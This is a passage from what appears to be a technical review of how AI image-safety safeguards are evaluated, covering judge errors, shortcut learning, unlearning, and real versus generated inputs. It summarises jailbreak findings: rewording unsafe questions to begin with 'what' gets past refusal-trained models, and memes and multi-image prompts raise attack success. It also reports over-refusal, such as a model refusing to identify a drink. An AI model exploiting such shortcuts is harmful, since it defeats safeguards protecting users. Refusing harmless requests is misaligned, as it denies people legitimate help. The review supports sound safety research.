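McNemar's test excludes the 86 weapons that gave the same result both ways. If presentation made no difference, each of the other 14 would be equally likely to differ in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then occur about 1.3% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.013).

Zhang and colleagues publish these counts, so readers can recalculate the results. In one comparison, six harmful answers disappeared and no new ones appeared (*p* = 0.031). In another, five disappeared and no new ones appeared (*p* = 0.063). The two comparisons differ by only one answer, but their *p* values fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold.

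McNemar's test compares two rates, but the gap is calculated from four. Researchers can calculate the change for each weapon as a render, subtract the change for the same weapon as a photograph, and average the results. They can estimate the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, which resamples the list of weapons many times with replacement and keeps each weapon's four results together. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses this method to compare language models.

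A small study can miss a large gap, so a non-significant result does not prove there is none. To support a claim of no meaningful gap, the whole confidence interval should lie within a range that researchers consider negligible. Zhang and colleagues set this range at 10 points either way for some of their comparisons. An interval from −3 to +9 would meet that standard, but one from −15 to +20 would not, even though both include zero.

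Running many tests also produces false positives. When there is no real difference, about one test in 20 will still appear significant at the 0.05 threshold. Zhang and colleagues corrected 69 tests for this, and two small results stopped being significant. They report that they grouped the tests for correction only after seeing the measurements.

### Errors by the judge

People rarely check every output themselves, so most safety rates come from an automatic judge. Suppose an image generator produces harmful pictures 20% of the time, whether users ask for photographs or 3D-style renders. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful photographs but only 70% of the harmful renders, and never raises a false alarm, the measured failure rates will be 18% and 14%, a 4-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

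More generally, let *f* be the true failure rate, *a* the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and *b* the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

*m* = *a* *f* + *b* (1 − *f*)

If *a* and *b* stay the same before and after training, subtracting one measured rate from the other cancels the false alarms, but the measured effect is only (*a* − *b*) times the true one. With the detector's error rates, the 85-point effect on renders in the first table would be measured as 59.5 points and the 40-point effect on photographs as 36, so the measured gap would be 23.5 points instead of 45.

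Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the formula:

*f* = (*m* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

People label a sample of outputs to estimate *a* and *b*, and the final confidence interval includes the uncertainty in those estimates. In one example, getting that interval to less than 10 points wide in total takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited judged outputs.

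The correction still works if harmful outputs become more or less common, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change between renders and photographs, so each kind of image needs its own labelled sample. Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can also differ between two language models answering multiple-choice questions. On biology questions, one judge's quality, measured as *a* − *b* (0 is useless, 1 is perfect), was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models gave high confidence that the less accurate one was more accurate.

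#### Checks against people

High agreement between a judge model and people can hide errors that mostly go one way. In *Reading Scene States* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, agreed with the majority of three people on 46 of 50 replies from a vision-language model. The people counted 40 attacks as successful and the judge counted 36, so all four disagreements must have been successful attacks that the judge missed.

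*SARSteer* (2025), which studies audio models, found that its judge's errors were mostly false alarms. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of 500 replies as unsafe and missed 3 that were, so it rated 45.2% unsafe, while people rated 37.2% unsafe. *SARSteer* concludes that it has, if anything, underestimated the benefit of its safeguard. That would follow if the judge made the same errors with and without the safeguard, but the counts combine the two conditions, so they don't show whether it did.

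Agreement also depends on what the judge receives. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), the judges' kappa with people was only 0.20 to 0.30, but rose to 0.45 to 0.55 when the judges also received reference answers. The judge in *EviSafe* (2026) reached 0.89 on whether models had made the right safety decision. It received the correct annotation for each scene instead of the picture, which made the task easier.

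Judges are even less accurate on difficult material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on text replies to harmful requests, most of which used attack methods. Accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, and was often close to chance. The sample was hard because another judge had already flagged every reply as harmful, and people agreed with it in only 1,437 cases, so the four judges would probably do better on a normal mix of replies. The variation between models is still a problem for studies of transfer between model families, because a change in the judge's accuracy could look like a change in safety.

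In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) had people label 2,869 replies to requests in short comics. Automatic judges were reasonably reliable on clearly harmful replies. On sensitive but harmless topics, a majority vote of the judges wrongly flagged 23.4% of harmless replies and missed 42.2% of harmful ones. These errors are particularly damaging for a study of over-refusal, which needs hard negatives close to these topics.

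The most useful check compares the judge's labels with human labels separately in each condition. Zhang and colleagues did this using labels from a related experiment. Their judge overestimated refusals by 4.1 points for text alone and by 7.8 points with images. The difference, calculated before rounding, was 3.8 points, but its 95% interval was wide (−8.3 to +15.9) because each condition had only about 50 labels. An error at the top of that range could account for most of a 23-point effect, but not most of a 50-point one.

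A second judge is useful but does not replace human labelling, because two judges can agree and both be wrong. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026), people labelled 1,280 samples and agreed with the judge more than 92% of the time on average, and a second judge repeated the main comparison. Judges can also give very different absolute rates. Zhang and colleagues found that attack success rates on the same stored replies differed by a factor of two to four between judges, mainly because they scored partly completed code differently.

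Detectors for image generators have similar problems. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a widely used nudity detector on pictures chosen because the nudity was easy to see. Its accuracy was only 68% to 73%, and it missed 11.94% even on simpler generated pictures. Some safeguards use such a detector to steer the generator. Scoring the result with the same detector is then unreliable, because the generator may have learned to avoid only what the detector catches. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) added two independent judges for this reason. One, GPT-4o, declined to score some unsafe pictures, so the researchers counted every declined picture as unsafe. Dropping those pictures would have made the generator look safer.

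Human judgements are an imperfect standard too. The annotators of *UnsafeBench* had an agreement (kappa) of only 0.47 on whether pictures were safe or unsafe. In the image-to-3D study, Liu and colleagues had people check the judge's danger scores but not its decisions about cubes. The 240 shapes in that check came from Trellis-1 and VAST-3D, not from the generator they had trained to return cubes.

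### Lost quality and over-refusal

A safeguard can reduce harmful outputs by making all outputs worse. If a user asks for a person on a beach and the generator returns grey noise, a nudity detector will count the picture as safe. *ASCG* (2026) warns that this kind of collapse can look like safety when a detector is the only measure. Detectors may also flag ordinary swimwear, so generators that remove too much score better. A low flag rate also does not show that the requested scene survived, so *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends reading detector results beside those of a vision-language model.

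Over-refusal can cancel out much of a safety gain. Tan and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and put both into the same comic templates. Two of the three defences they tested greatly reduced harmful replies from most models, but for several models they also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by more than 80 percentage points.

The number of attempts per object also has to be the same for renders and photographs. GPT-5 mini refused between 0% and 11% of the harmless requests in each of the five comic formats, but the combined refusal rate across all five was 25%. If researchers tried five photographs of each object but only one render, and counted any failure, they would find a gap even if the model was equally reliable on both.

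Whether a safeguard is worth its cost depends on how common harmful requests are. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, Δ_benign the increase in spoiled harmless requests and Δ_harmful the decrease in harmful outputs. Zhang and colleagues give a break-even value:

*k* = ((1 − π) / π) × (Δ_benign / Δ_harmful)

The safeguard is worthwhile if one harmful output is more than *k* times as bad as one spoiled harmless request. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and the cube training spoils an extra 10% of harmless requests for both renders and photographs. With the effects in the first table, *k* is about 12 for renders and 25 for photographs. A developer who considers a harmful output 20 times as bad as a spoiled harmless request should therefore use the safeguard if users send renders, but not if they send photographs.

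## How safety training comes to rely on the wrong feature

Training adjusts a model until it gives the right outputs on the training examples, regardless of which features it uses, so the model may learn a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that shortcuts also work on new examples of the same kind as the training examples, and fail only when the examples change systematically.

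Their simplest case is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by position. Position, shape and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fitted the training pictures, so there were at least three rules the network could have learned. Nothing in the pictures indicated which one the researchers wanted.

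The same thing happens with photographs. Networks trained on pictures of cows in pasture fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A network that detected pneumonia on X-rays did badly at new hospitals because it had learned to recognise each hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. Standard image classifiers also rely heavily on texture, so they may label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. This matters when a weapon is disguised by changing its material. More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because large datasets usually contain systematic biases too.

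### Metal and finger holes

Suppose, with invented figures, that developers train a model on 1,000 renders of weapons and 1,000 renders of harmless objects. A metallic surface appears in 95% of the harmful pictures. A dangerous shape, such as a row of finger holes, is visible in 90%, because the camera angle hides it in the rest. Neither feature appears in the harmless pictures, and the two occur independently of each other. The model could learn any of these rules:

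| Flag the picture if it shows | Harmful renders caught | Disguised weapons caught |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | 95% | 0% |
| A dangerous shape | 90% | 90% |
| Either one | 99.5% | 90% |
| Both together | 85.5% | 0% |

In the last column, a disguise has replaced the metal with a material such as painted wood but left the shape unchanged. A model that can use only one feature will be more accurate in training if it uses metal, but it will then miss every disguised weapon. A test on new renders would not reveal the mistake, because metal would again be more accurate than shape, by 95% to 90%.

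The shortcut is not inevitable, because a real network can combine features. The best rule for the training pictures is to flag any that show either the shape or the metal, and this rule also works on disguised weapons. But only 45 of the 1,000 harmful renders show the shape without the metal, so the network has few examples that it can classify correctly only by using the shape. Finger holes are probably also harder to detect than a shiny surface.

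The metal rule would also cause over-refusal. It makes no mistakes on the harmless training pictures, but it would flag any user's photo of a steel spoon.

### A limit on the error

The standard theoretical result on this problem comes from domain adaptation, the study of how to use a model on data that differ from its training data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for any rule *h* that a model could learn,

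error on new inputs ≤ error on old inputs + ½ *d* + λ

The result applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to refuse. If the old inputs are renders and the new ones are photographs, the terms have the following meanings:

- The error on old inputs is how often *h* is wrong about renders. An ordinary test on new renders measures this.
- The divergence *d* measures how far renders and photographs differ in ways that matter to the model. For any two rules that the model could have learned, compare how often they disagree on renders with how often they disagree on photographs. The largest such difference, over all pairs of rules, is ½ *d*. Estimating it takes no labels, only a supply of both kinds of picture.
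- The last term, λ, is the error of the best single rule for both kinds of picture, adding its error on renders to its error on photographs. Measuring it requires labelled photographs.

For the invented example, assume that half of all inputs are harmful, that the new inputs are the disguised weapons with the same harmless pictures, and that the model can learn only the metal rule or the shape rule. The two rules disagree on 7% of the old inputs and 45% of the new ones, so ½ *d* is the difference, 38 points. The shape rule has the lower total error, with 5% on each kind of input, so λ is 10 points. For the metal rule, the limit on the error on new inputs is 2.5 + 38 + 10 = 50.5%, and the true error is 50%. For the shape rule, the limit is 5 + 38 + 10 = 53%, but the true error is only 5%.

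The limit holds for both rules but is slightly lower for the one that fails. A developer who knew all three terms could see that a large failure was possible, but would still need to test the model on disguised weapons to find out whether it had happened.

The last term is large when harmful and harmless things look alike, as a real gun and a toy gun can in a dim photograph. Ben-David and colleagues point out that no rule then does well on both kinds of input, so training on the old kind alone can't be expected to produce a good one. The developers would need other information, such as what the user plans to do with the object, because more renders would not help.

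The formula is more useful for understanding the problem than for calculating a guarantee. When developers estimate *d* from a sample, they must add a term for sampling error, which grows with the model's flexibility, measured by its VC dimension (the largest number of examples that the model's possible rules can label in every possible way). With 10,000 pictures of each kind and a VC dimension of 1,000, this term is about 5.6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the formula then gives no information. Large neural networks usually have a much higher VC dimension than that.

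One popular approach is to reduce *d* by training the image encoder until renders and photographs look alike to the rest of the model. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that this can raise λ, the best achievable joint error, which was much higher with one such encoder than with an ordinary pre-trained network. For example, an encoder could remove the difference between rings and knuckle dusters along with the difference between renders and photographs.

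### Real and generated pictures are easy to tell apart

A model can use the source of a picture as a shortcut only if it can detect the source. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained ordinary image classifiers to separate real pictures from generated ones that often fool people. Most of the classifiers were more than 98% accurate. In a control test, classifiers had to separate two batches of pictures from the same generator, and their accuracy was about 50%, which is chance.

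The cue is spread across the picture. You et al. examined one generator closely and found that any region of its images was enough to identify the source. The classifiers struggled only when given very little beyond the coarsest patterns of light and dark, so the generator had apparently reproduced those patterns well and left traces in the finer detail.

One classifier reached only 86% accuracy on a stronger generator. When classifiers had to sort pictures into four groups, one real and three from different text-to-image generators, accuracy ranged from 76% to 93%. It ranged from 65% to 92% when the researchers froze a general-purpose encoder and trained only a simple classifier on its output. An image's source may therefore be a weaker cue in safety training that leaves the image encoder unchanged. The generators date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may leave fewer traces.

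These accuracies can be used to estimate a simpler version of the *d* in the domain-adaptation limit. Ben-David and colleagues show that if a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of input apart is wrong about a share *e* of a balanced set, the estimate is 2(1 − 2*e*), which runs from 0 for guessing to 2 for perfect separation. At 98% accuracy, it is 1.92. The *d* in the limit is normally at least as large, so half of it would be at least 0.96, and the limit would rule out almost no error rate.

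A safeguard can still work when the two sources are easy to tell apart, because a picture's source helps in training only if it correlates with harm. If half of the harmful pictures and half of the harmless ones are generated, the source doesn't help the model find the right answer. But if all the harmful pictures are generated and all the harmless ones are photographs, a model that detects the source with 98% accuracy gets 98% of the training answers right without learning anything about weapons. It would then flag only about 2% of photographed weapons, but nearly every generated picture of a harmless object. Source and harm also largely coincided in the 3D shapes that Liu and colleagues used for the cube training, although there is no direct evidence that their model used this cue.

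### Opening words in VLGuard

The clearest demonstration of a shortcut in safety training comes from *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), which examined models that had learned to refuse from VLGuard, a dataset of pictures and questions. More than 80% of the safe questions, which came with ordinary answers, began with "what". Questions beginning with "share" appeared only among the unsafe ones, which came with refusals, and "can" was also closely tied to refusals. A model could therefore get many of the training answers right from the first word, without considering the picture or the rest of the question.

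Chen and colleagues tested whether models did this by rewriting unsafe test questions to begin with the word typical of safe ones, while keeping their meaning. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight vision-language model. The attack success rate was close to zero on the original questions and rose to 29% with one rewording (a separate table in the paper gives 24.7%). With three or more rewordings of each question, at least one succeeded for more than half of the questions, and this share approached 90% as more rewordings were added.

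The extra attempts alone could explain part of the increase after several rewordings. Chen and colleagues controlled for this by paraphrasing the questions without the typical opening, and those versions remained ineffective. They also hid individual words from the model, and hiding the opening word of a reworded unsafe question sharply raised the probability of a refusal.

One rewording also raised the attack success rate of the original model, without safety training, from 64.3% to 74.4%. Safety training therefore lowered the rate by 64 points on the original questions and by about 50 points on the reworded ones, a generalisation gap of roughly 14 points. It removed 99.6% of the original model's failures on the original questions and 67% on the reworded ones. The trained model had learned something about harmful content, but much less than one would infer from its near-perfect score on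 the original questions.

The same shortcut caused over-refusal. When Chen and colleagues reworded harmless questions to begin with "share", the refusal rate rose from 4.5% to about 92%. In one example, the model refused to identify the type of drink in a picture.

Results from a second dataset, SPA-VL, support the explanation that the association comes from the data and not from the words themselves. In SPA-VL, the questions paired with preferred refusals often began with "what". After preference training on this dataset, a model became more likely to refuse harmless questions that began with "what", and its refusal rate rose from about 39% to 79%. The same word had made the first model more likely to answer.

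Chen and colleagues also added noise, blur and colour changes to the VLGuard pictures. Attack success after three rewordings barely changed, staying between 54% and 55%. This shows that a test of altered pictures can miss a shortcut in the text. The changes were mild, though, and the experiment did not compare photographs with renders.

#### The same pattern in other models

Models newer than LLaVA-1.5 also respond to features unrelated to the request. Zhang and colleagues attached a blank white image to harmless questions on sensitive topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of these questions without the image and 63% with it, while its refusal rate on neutral instructions stayed at 2%. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 12% to 46%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three of the open-weight models showed almost no change.

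Users may attach images more often to risky requests, in which case some extra caution would be reasonable. But a blank image's colour and size also affected refusals, and neither is evidence of risk. Zhang and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, so they can't say whether safety training caused the effect.

Filters that check a model's replies can also learn shortcuts. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two training datasets in which replies with refusal phrases were almost always labelled harmless. Filters trained on that data tended to treat such phrases as evidence of safety.

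### Unlearning as a remedy

Chen and colleagues traced the problem to the refusals in the training data. If every unsafe question comes with a refusal, any word common in those questions can become a signal to refuse. Because unlearning changes the model's behaviour on unsafe material without giving it a refusal to copy, they proposed it and tested two methods.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activations on unsafe material. For an unsafe question and answer *x*, it minimises

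‖*M*(*x*) − *c* *v*‖²

where *M*(*x*) stands for the activations at a chosen layer, *v* is a random vector and *c* sets its size. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) instead trains the model to move away from the original model's behaviour on unsafe questions. Both methods also need a retain set. Standard retain losses often made the vision-language models unstable, so Chen and colleagues added ordinary training on harmless questions.

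Their results for the 7-billion-parameter model on VLGuard were as follows:

| Training | Attack success, original questions | Attack success, three rewordings | Harmless questions refused, original | Harmless questions refused, one rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Refusals | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

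Both methods were slightly less safe than refusal training on the original questions but much safer on the reworded ones, and they greatly reduced over-refusal. Accuracy on a general test of questions about pictures fell from 78.5% to about 77%. The gains were similar for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, but Chen and colleagues did not test larger models or other model families.

Some of the improvement may come from the counting method. Only 4.8% of RMU's replies to the original unsafe questions were refusals, and 94% were irrelevant to the question. For NPO, the split was about even. An irrelevant reply prevents harm, but it doesn't tell the user that the model has declined or why. The over-refusal rate apparently counts only refusals, so the table would not show whether RMU also gave irrelevant replies to harmless questions. The small loss of general accuracy suggests that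 such replies were uncommon for ordinary questions, but they could still be common for harmless questions similar to the unsafe ones, which the general tests don't cover.

Unlearning can also create a shortcut. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, studied RMU, NPO and related methods in text models. They found that a single word from the forget set could disrupt the answer to an unrelated, harmless question. They attribute this to the methods tying words in the forget set to scrambled activations, much as VLGuard ties "share" to refusals. Adding small random noise to the activations on harmless examples during training made the models less sensitive to these words.

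Unlearning may also leave the unwanted knowledge in the model. Dang and colleagues conclude that these methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it, and they list earlier studies in which it came back after the model was trained further, even on unrelated tasks, or after its weights were compressed. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that models unlearned with two variants of representation misdirection are not robust to attempts to recover the knowledge. Unlearning looks like a good way to avoid one particular shortcut, but the evidence doesn't show that it removes the underlying ability.

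### Changing what goes with harm

Another approach keeps the refusals and changes the harmless examples. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this on text models in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They took harmful training requests and removed only the harmful part. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents from the cabinet legally. A Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before safety training and all of them after training on harmful requests alone. Adding ordinary harmless instructions to the training, with four times the weight of the harmful requests, lowered the refusal rate only to 71%.

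The model refused cleaned-up requests less often the further they were from the original wording, which suggests that it had learned to associate the harmless parts of the harmful requests with refusal. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general instructions in the training data with 248 harmless requests built from the harmful ones. The refusal rate fell from 96% to 1% on maths problems and from 96% to 56% on a harder set of harmless requests. The model became slightly less safe, with attack success on one benchmark rising from 1.4% to 8%, compared with 86% before any safety training.

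The equivalent for renders would be to give harmless objects the same incidental features as the weapons: the same metal, white background and generator. Suppose 95% of the harmless renders in the invented example were metallic too. The metal rule would then classify only half of the training pictures correctly, while the shape rule would classify 95% correctly, so training would favour the shape rule.

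Developers can also tell the model which parts of a picture to ignore. Software that creates or edits a training picture can often record where each pixel came from, known as its provenance. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, use this record to discourage reliance on backgrounds and artefacts. When an image generator has edited everything except the object, they add the following penalty to the usual training loss:

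‖(1 − *m*) ⊙ ∇*f*(*x*)‖²

The mask *m* is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) measures how much a small change to each pixel would affect the model's score for the correct label. The penalty is large when pixels outside the object influence the answer.

Nagano and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird, so a model can use it as a shortcut. Training on edited pictures alone gave 71.4% accuracy, and adding the penalty raised this to 80.7%. On a dataset of 200 bird species without such a strong background cue, accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 72.0%. In a related test of locating birds in pictures, the correct mask did better than a random mask or a penalty on the whole picture, so the gain there depended on knowing where the bird was.

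Nagano and colleagues did not test the method on harmful content. It should suit renders, because rendering software can supply a perfect mask of the object. But the penalty applies only outside the object. It could stop a model from using the white background behind a knuckle duster, but the metal and the finger holes are both inside the mask, so developers would still have to vary the material to stop the model from relying on the metal.

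## Rendered, generated and photographed inputs compared

A simple classifier can usually tell a generated picture from a photograph, but a safeguard won't necessarily treat the two differently. Researchers have compared the two directly in several kinds of model, with mixed results. In most of these comparisons, the pictures also differed in other ways, such as their subject, their layout or how well they matched the request.

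### Image safety classifiers

Qu and colleagues used UnsafeBench, their collection of real-world and AI-generated pictures, to test five purpose-built safety classifiers and three general-purpose vision-language models. The study is from 2024 and describes an earlier generation of filters. These are the F1 scores for sexual images:

| Model | Pictures it learned from | Real-world | Generated | Change |
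|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | Not listed | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| NSFW_Detector | Real-world | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| NudeNet | Real-world | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | General-purpose model | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
| LLaVA | General-purpose model | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |

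The first four rows mostly fit the simple explanation that a classifier works best on the kind of picture it was trained on. NSFW_Detector and NudeNet were trained on real-world pictures and did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained only on generated pictures and did better on them. SD_Filter, the safety filter supplied with the image generator Stable Diffusion, had the largest fall, but we can't attribute that to a mismatch with its training data because we don't know what that data was.

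This explanation doesn't fully account for LLaVA, which improved more on generated pictures than MultiHeaded did, although it had no specific training in detecting unsafe generated pictures. Some other difference between the two sets must have made the generated one easier for LLaVA.

Results in other categories suggest that the subjects of the pictures differed. Q16, another classifier trained on real-world pictures, covers nine categories other than sexual images. It did worse on generated pictures in five and better in four, and GPT-4V's scores moved in the same direction in all nine. On deception, Q16 fell from 0.762 to 0.384 and GPT-4V from 0.827 to 0.422. On public and personal health, Q16 rose from 0.144 to 0.615 and GPT-4V from 0.405 to 0.621.

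Two such different models are unlikely to have the same weakness in every category. More probably, searches with the same keywords returned different kinds of pictures from the web and from a gallery of AI art. The share of unsafe pictures may also have differed, which can change F1 a lot within a single category. For example, if 10% of the health pictures from the web and 45% of those from the gallery were unsafe (invented figures), a classifier that flagged every picture would have an F1 of 0.18 on the web pictures and 0.62 on the gallery pictures.

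#### Oil paintings and grids

Qu and colleagues also looked for visible causes by grouping the pictures the classifiers got wrong. Many of the generated pictures showed nudity or violence in an artistic style. Others were grids of four or nine smaller pictures, a layout that generators often produced at the time.

They then tested both features on real-world pictures, starting with 40 that NSFW_Detector, NudeNet or Q16 had classified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to redraw each one as an oil painting at six strengths, and also made 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 grids. After they removed cases in which the editing had changed the content, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. The classifiers generally became less accurate as the painted style grew stronger and the grids grew larger.

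Unlike the main comparison, this design keeps the subject the same. But the researchers had chosen originals that the classifiers got right, so accuracy could only fall. The gradual decline with stronger styles is therefore better evidence than the fact that accuracy fell. The grid result also suggests that part of the gap has little to do with AI generation, since repeating a real photograph in a grid can also mislead a classifier.

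#### Pixel changes and mixed training data

Tiny pixel changes calculated to mislead a model also tended to work better on generated pictures. Qu and colleagues started with pictures that each model had classified correctly, altered them in four ways, and measured how often the model was still right. Six of the seven models did worse on generated pictures. MultiHeaded had the largest gap, with 50.7% accuracy on real-world pictures and 40.8% on generated ones. It had learned only from generated pictures, so unfamiliarity can't explain the gap. The classifiers were often less confident about generated pictures before the changes, so smaller changes could alter their answers.

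As a remedy, the researchers trained a version of LLaVA on both real-world and generated pictures. It scored 0.675 on a separate set of 800 generated pictures, compared with 0.577 for GPT-4V, which they credit to the generated pictures in the training data. However, another classifier they trained on the same data by a different method scored only 0.500, so the data alone did not guarantee a good result. Training a version only on the real-world pictures would have shown how much the generated ones helped.

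Most of the generated pictures in UnsafeBench came from one generator, Stable Diffusion. Newer filters may have been trained on far more generated images, and newer generators produce fewer obvious artefacts, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about filters in use today.

### Opposite results from vision-language models

For models that answer questions about pictures, one study found that real pictures were safer than generated ones and another found the reverse.

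*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Multi-Image Safety (MIS) dataset. Each test case combines two pictures with a neutrally worded request, and the combination is harmful. In 1,675 cases, at least one picture contains something openly dangerous, and in 510 cases neither does. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated the pictures for both groups. Another 100 cases use real pictures from LAION, a collection of images from the web.

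The table shows attack success rates for four of the 14 models and the average for all 14:

| Model | Generated, danger visible | Generated, no visible danger | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.3% | 39.4% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 65.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.0% | 89.4% | 81.0% |
| Idefics3-8B | 91.8% | 81.2% | 88.0% |
| Average of 14 | 78.0% | 79.6% | 70.0% |

All 14 models had a lower attack success rate on the real pictures than on the generated pictures with visible danger, and 13 of them also had a lower rate than on the other generated group. This consistency is weaker evidence than it would be if the models had been tested on different real cases, because all of them received the same 100. If those cases happened to be easy, every model's rate would be lower. A rate of 70% on 100 cases also has a margin of error of about 9 points, roughly the size of the average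 difference.

The measured gap also depends on the mix of cases. GPT-4o's scores on the two groups of generated pictures are 19 points apart, so its gap between generated and real pictures could be 4 points or 23, depending on which group the real cases resemble. Ding and colleagues suggest that the real pictures were simpler, often showing just the object, and closer to the models' training data.

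Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, asked whether tests with artificial pictures underestimate the danger of the pictures people share. Their benchmark, MemeSafetyBench, pairs internet memes with 46,599 harmful instructions and 3,831 harmless ones. In one experiment, they gave 514 of the harmful instructions to five open-weight models, varying the attached picture. Besides memes, they used three kinds of image from an older benchmark, MM-SafetyBench: typed text saved as an image, pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, and the two combined.

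The table below gives the average rates of harmful replies. In the second column, the model first described the picture and received the harmful instruction only in the next message.

| Attached picture | Single message | After describing the picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | – |
| Typed text | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Generated | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| Generated, with typed text | 54.2% | 46.5% |
| Meme | 59.0% | 47.0% |

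With a single message, memes produced the highest or joint-highest rate in all five models. They raised the rate over plain generated pictures by about 13 points in InternVL2.5-8B but by less than 1 point in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the models described the picture first, memes were still 7 points worse than plain generated pictures on average, but nearly equal to the two kinds of picture that contained text.

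Memes usually contain text, so they differ from a plain generated picture in more than realism. The closest match to a meme in the table is the generated picture with typed text, where the gap was 4.8 points with a single message and 0.5 points after a description. An automatic judge classified replies as harmful or not, so some of these small differences could also come from its errors.

#### How well the picture fits the request

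Both results can be true because the two studies chose their pictures differently. In MIS, the researchers generated the pictures to suit each request. A vision-language model then used the text of the request to rewrite the image generator's prompts, and the generator made a second, better-matched set. The real pictures came from a search for the two objects. In MemeSafetyBench, a language model wrote the instructions to suit each meme, while the other pictures were a random selection from the same broad category of harm.

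In each study, then, the kind of picture that fitted the request better produced more harm. Suppose an instruction asks for a false news story about the politician in the picture. A meme of that politician gives the model a subject for the story, but a random generated picture about misinformation might show an empty newsroom, which makes the request less coherent and could make the model less likely to comply.

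Complexity could also explain both results, because a model is less likely to detect a danger in a picture that it can't fully interpret. Ding and colleagues' real pictures may have been easier to interpret than their generated ones, whereas memes are often harder to interpret than the pictures in MM-SafetyBench because they depend on jokes and cultural references.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give a model each MemeSafetyBench instruction paired in turn with its own meme, a random meme, a picture generated for that instruction and a random generated picture. If fit matters rather than realism, the random meme should be no more dangerous than the random generated picture, and the two well-matched pictures should be more dangerous than either. If realism matters instead, both memes should be more dangerous than both generated pictures.

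Changing only the visual style of a picture seems to have a small effect. In *Reading Scene States*, researchers restyled 75 web images as pixel art, pencil sketches, oil paintings and film noir, and the average attack success rate across eight models stayed between 57.0% and 61.7%.

### Handwriting in a photograph and text added by software

Text in pictures allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can put the same word in the same place by hand or by computer. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,162 photographs, taken by nine people with different smartphones. Each photograph shows an everyday object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word handwritten on it, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". The researchers then made two more versions of each photograph. In one, they covered the writing with the colour of the note. In the other, they typed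 the word onto the blank note in a standard font and the colour of the original ink.

The tests covered 99 models of the type used as image encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, which match pictures to labels. They also covered 12 vision-language models, which answer in words. Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the misleading word.

| Type of model | Fall in accuracy, handwritten word | Fall in accuracy, digital word |
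|---|---|---|
| 99 models that match pictures to labels | 26 points | 36 points |
| 12 models that answer in words | 27 points | 24 points |

For the first group, the artificial version was clearly more misleading. This may be because a clean font is easier to read than handwriting at an angle in poor light. If so, a model that can read the handwriting should be misled equally often by both. The second group's results fit this explanation, but Westerhoff and colleagues didn't measure how well each model could read the notes.

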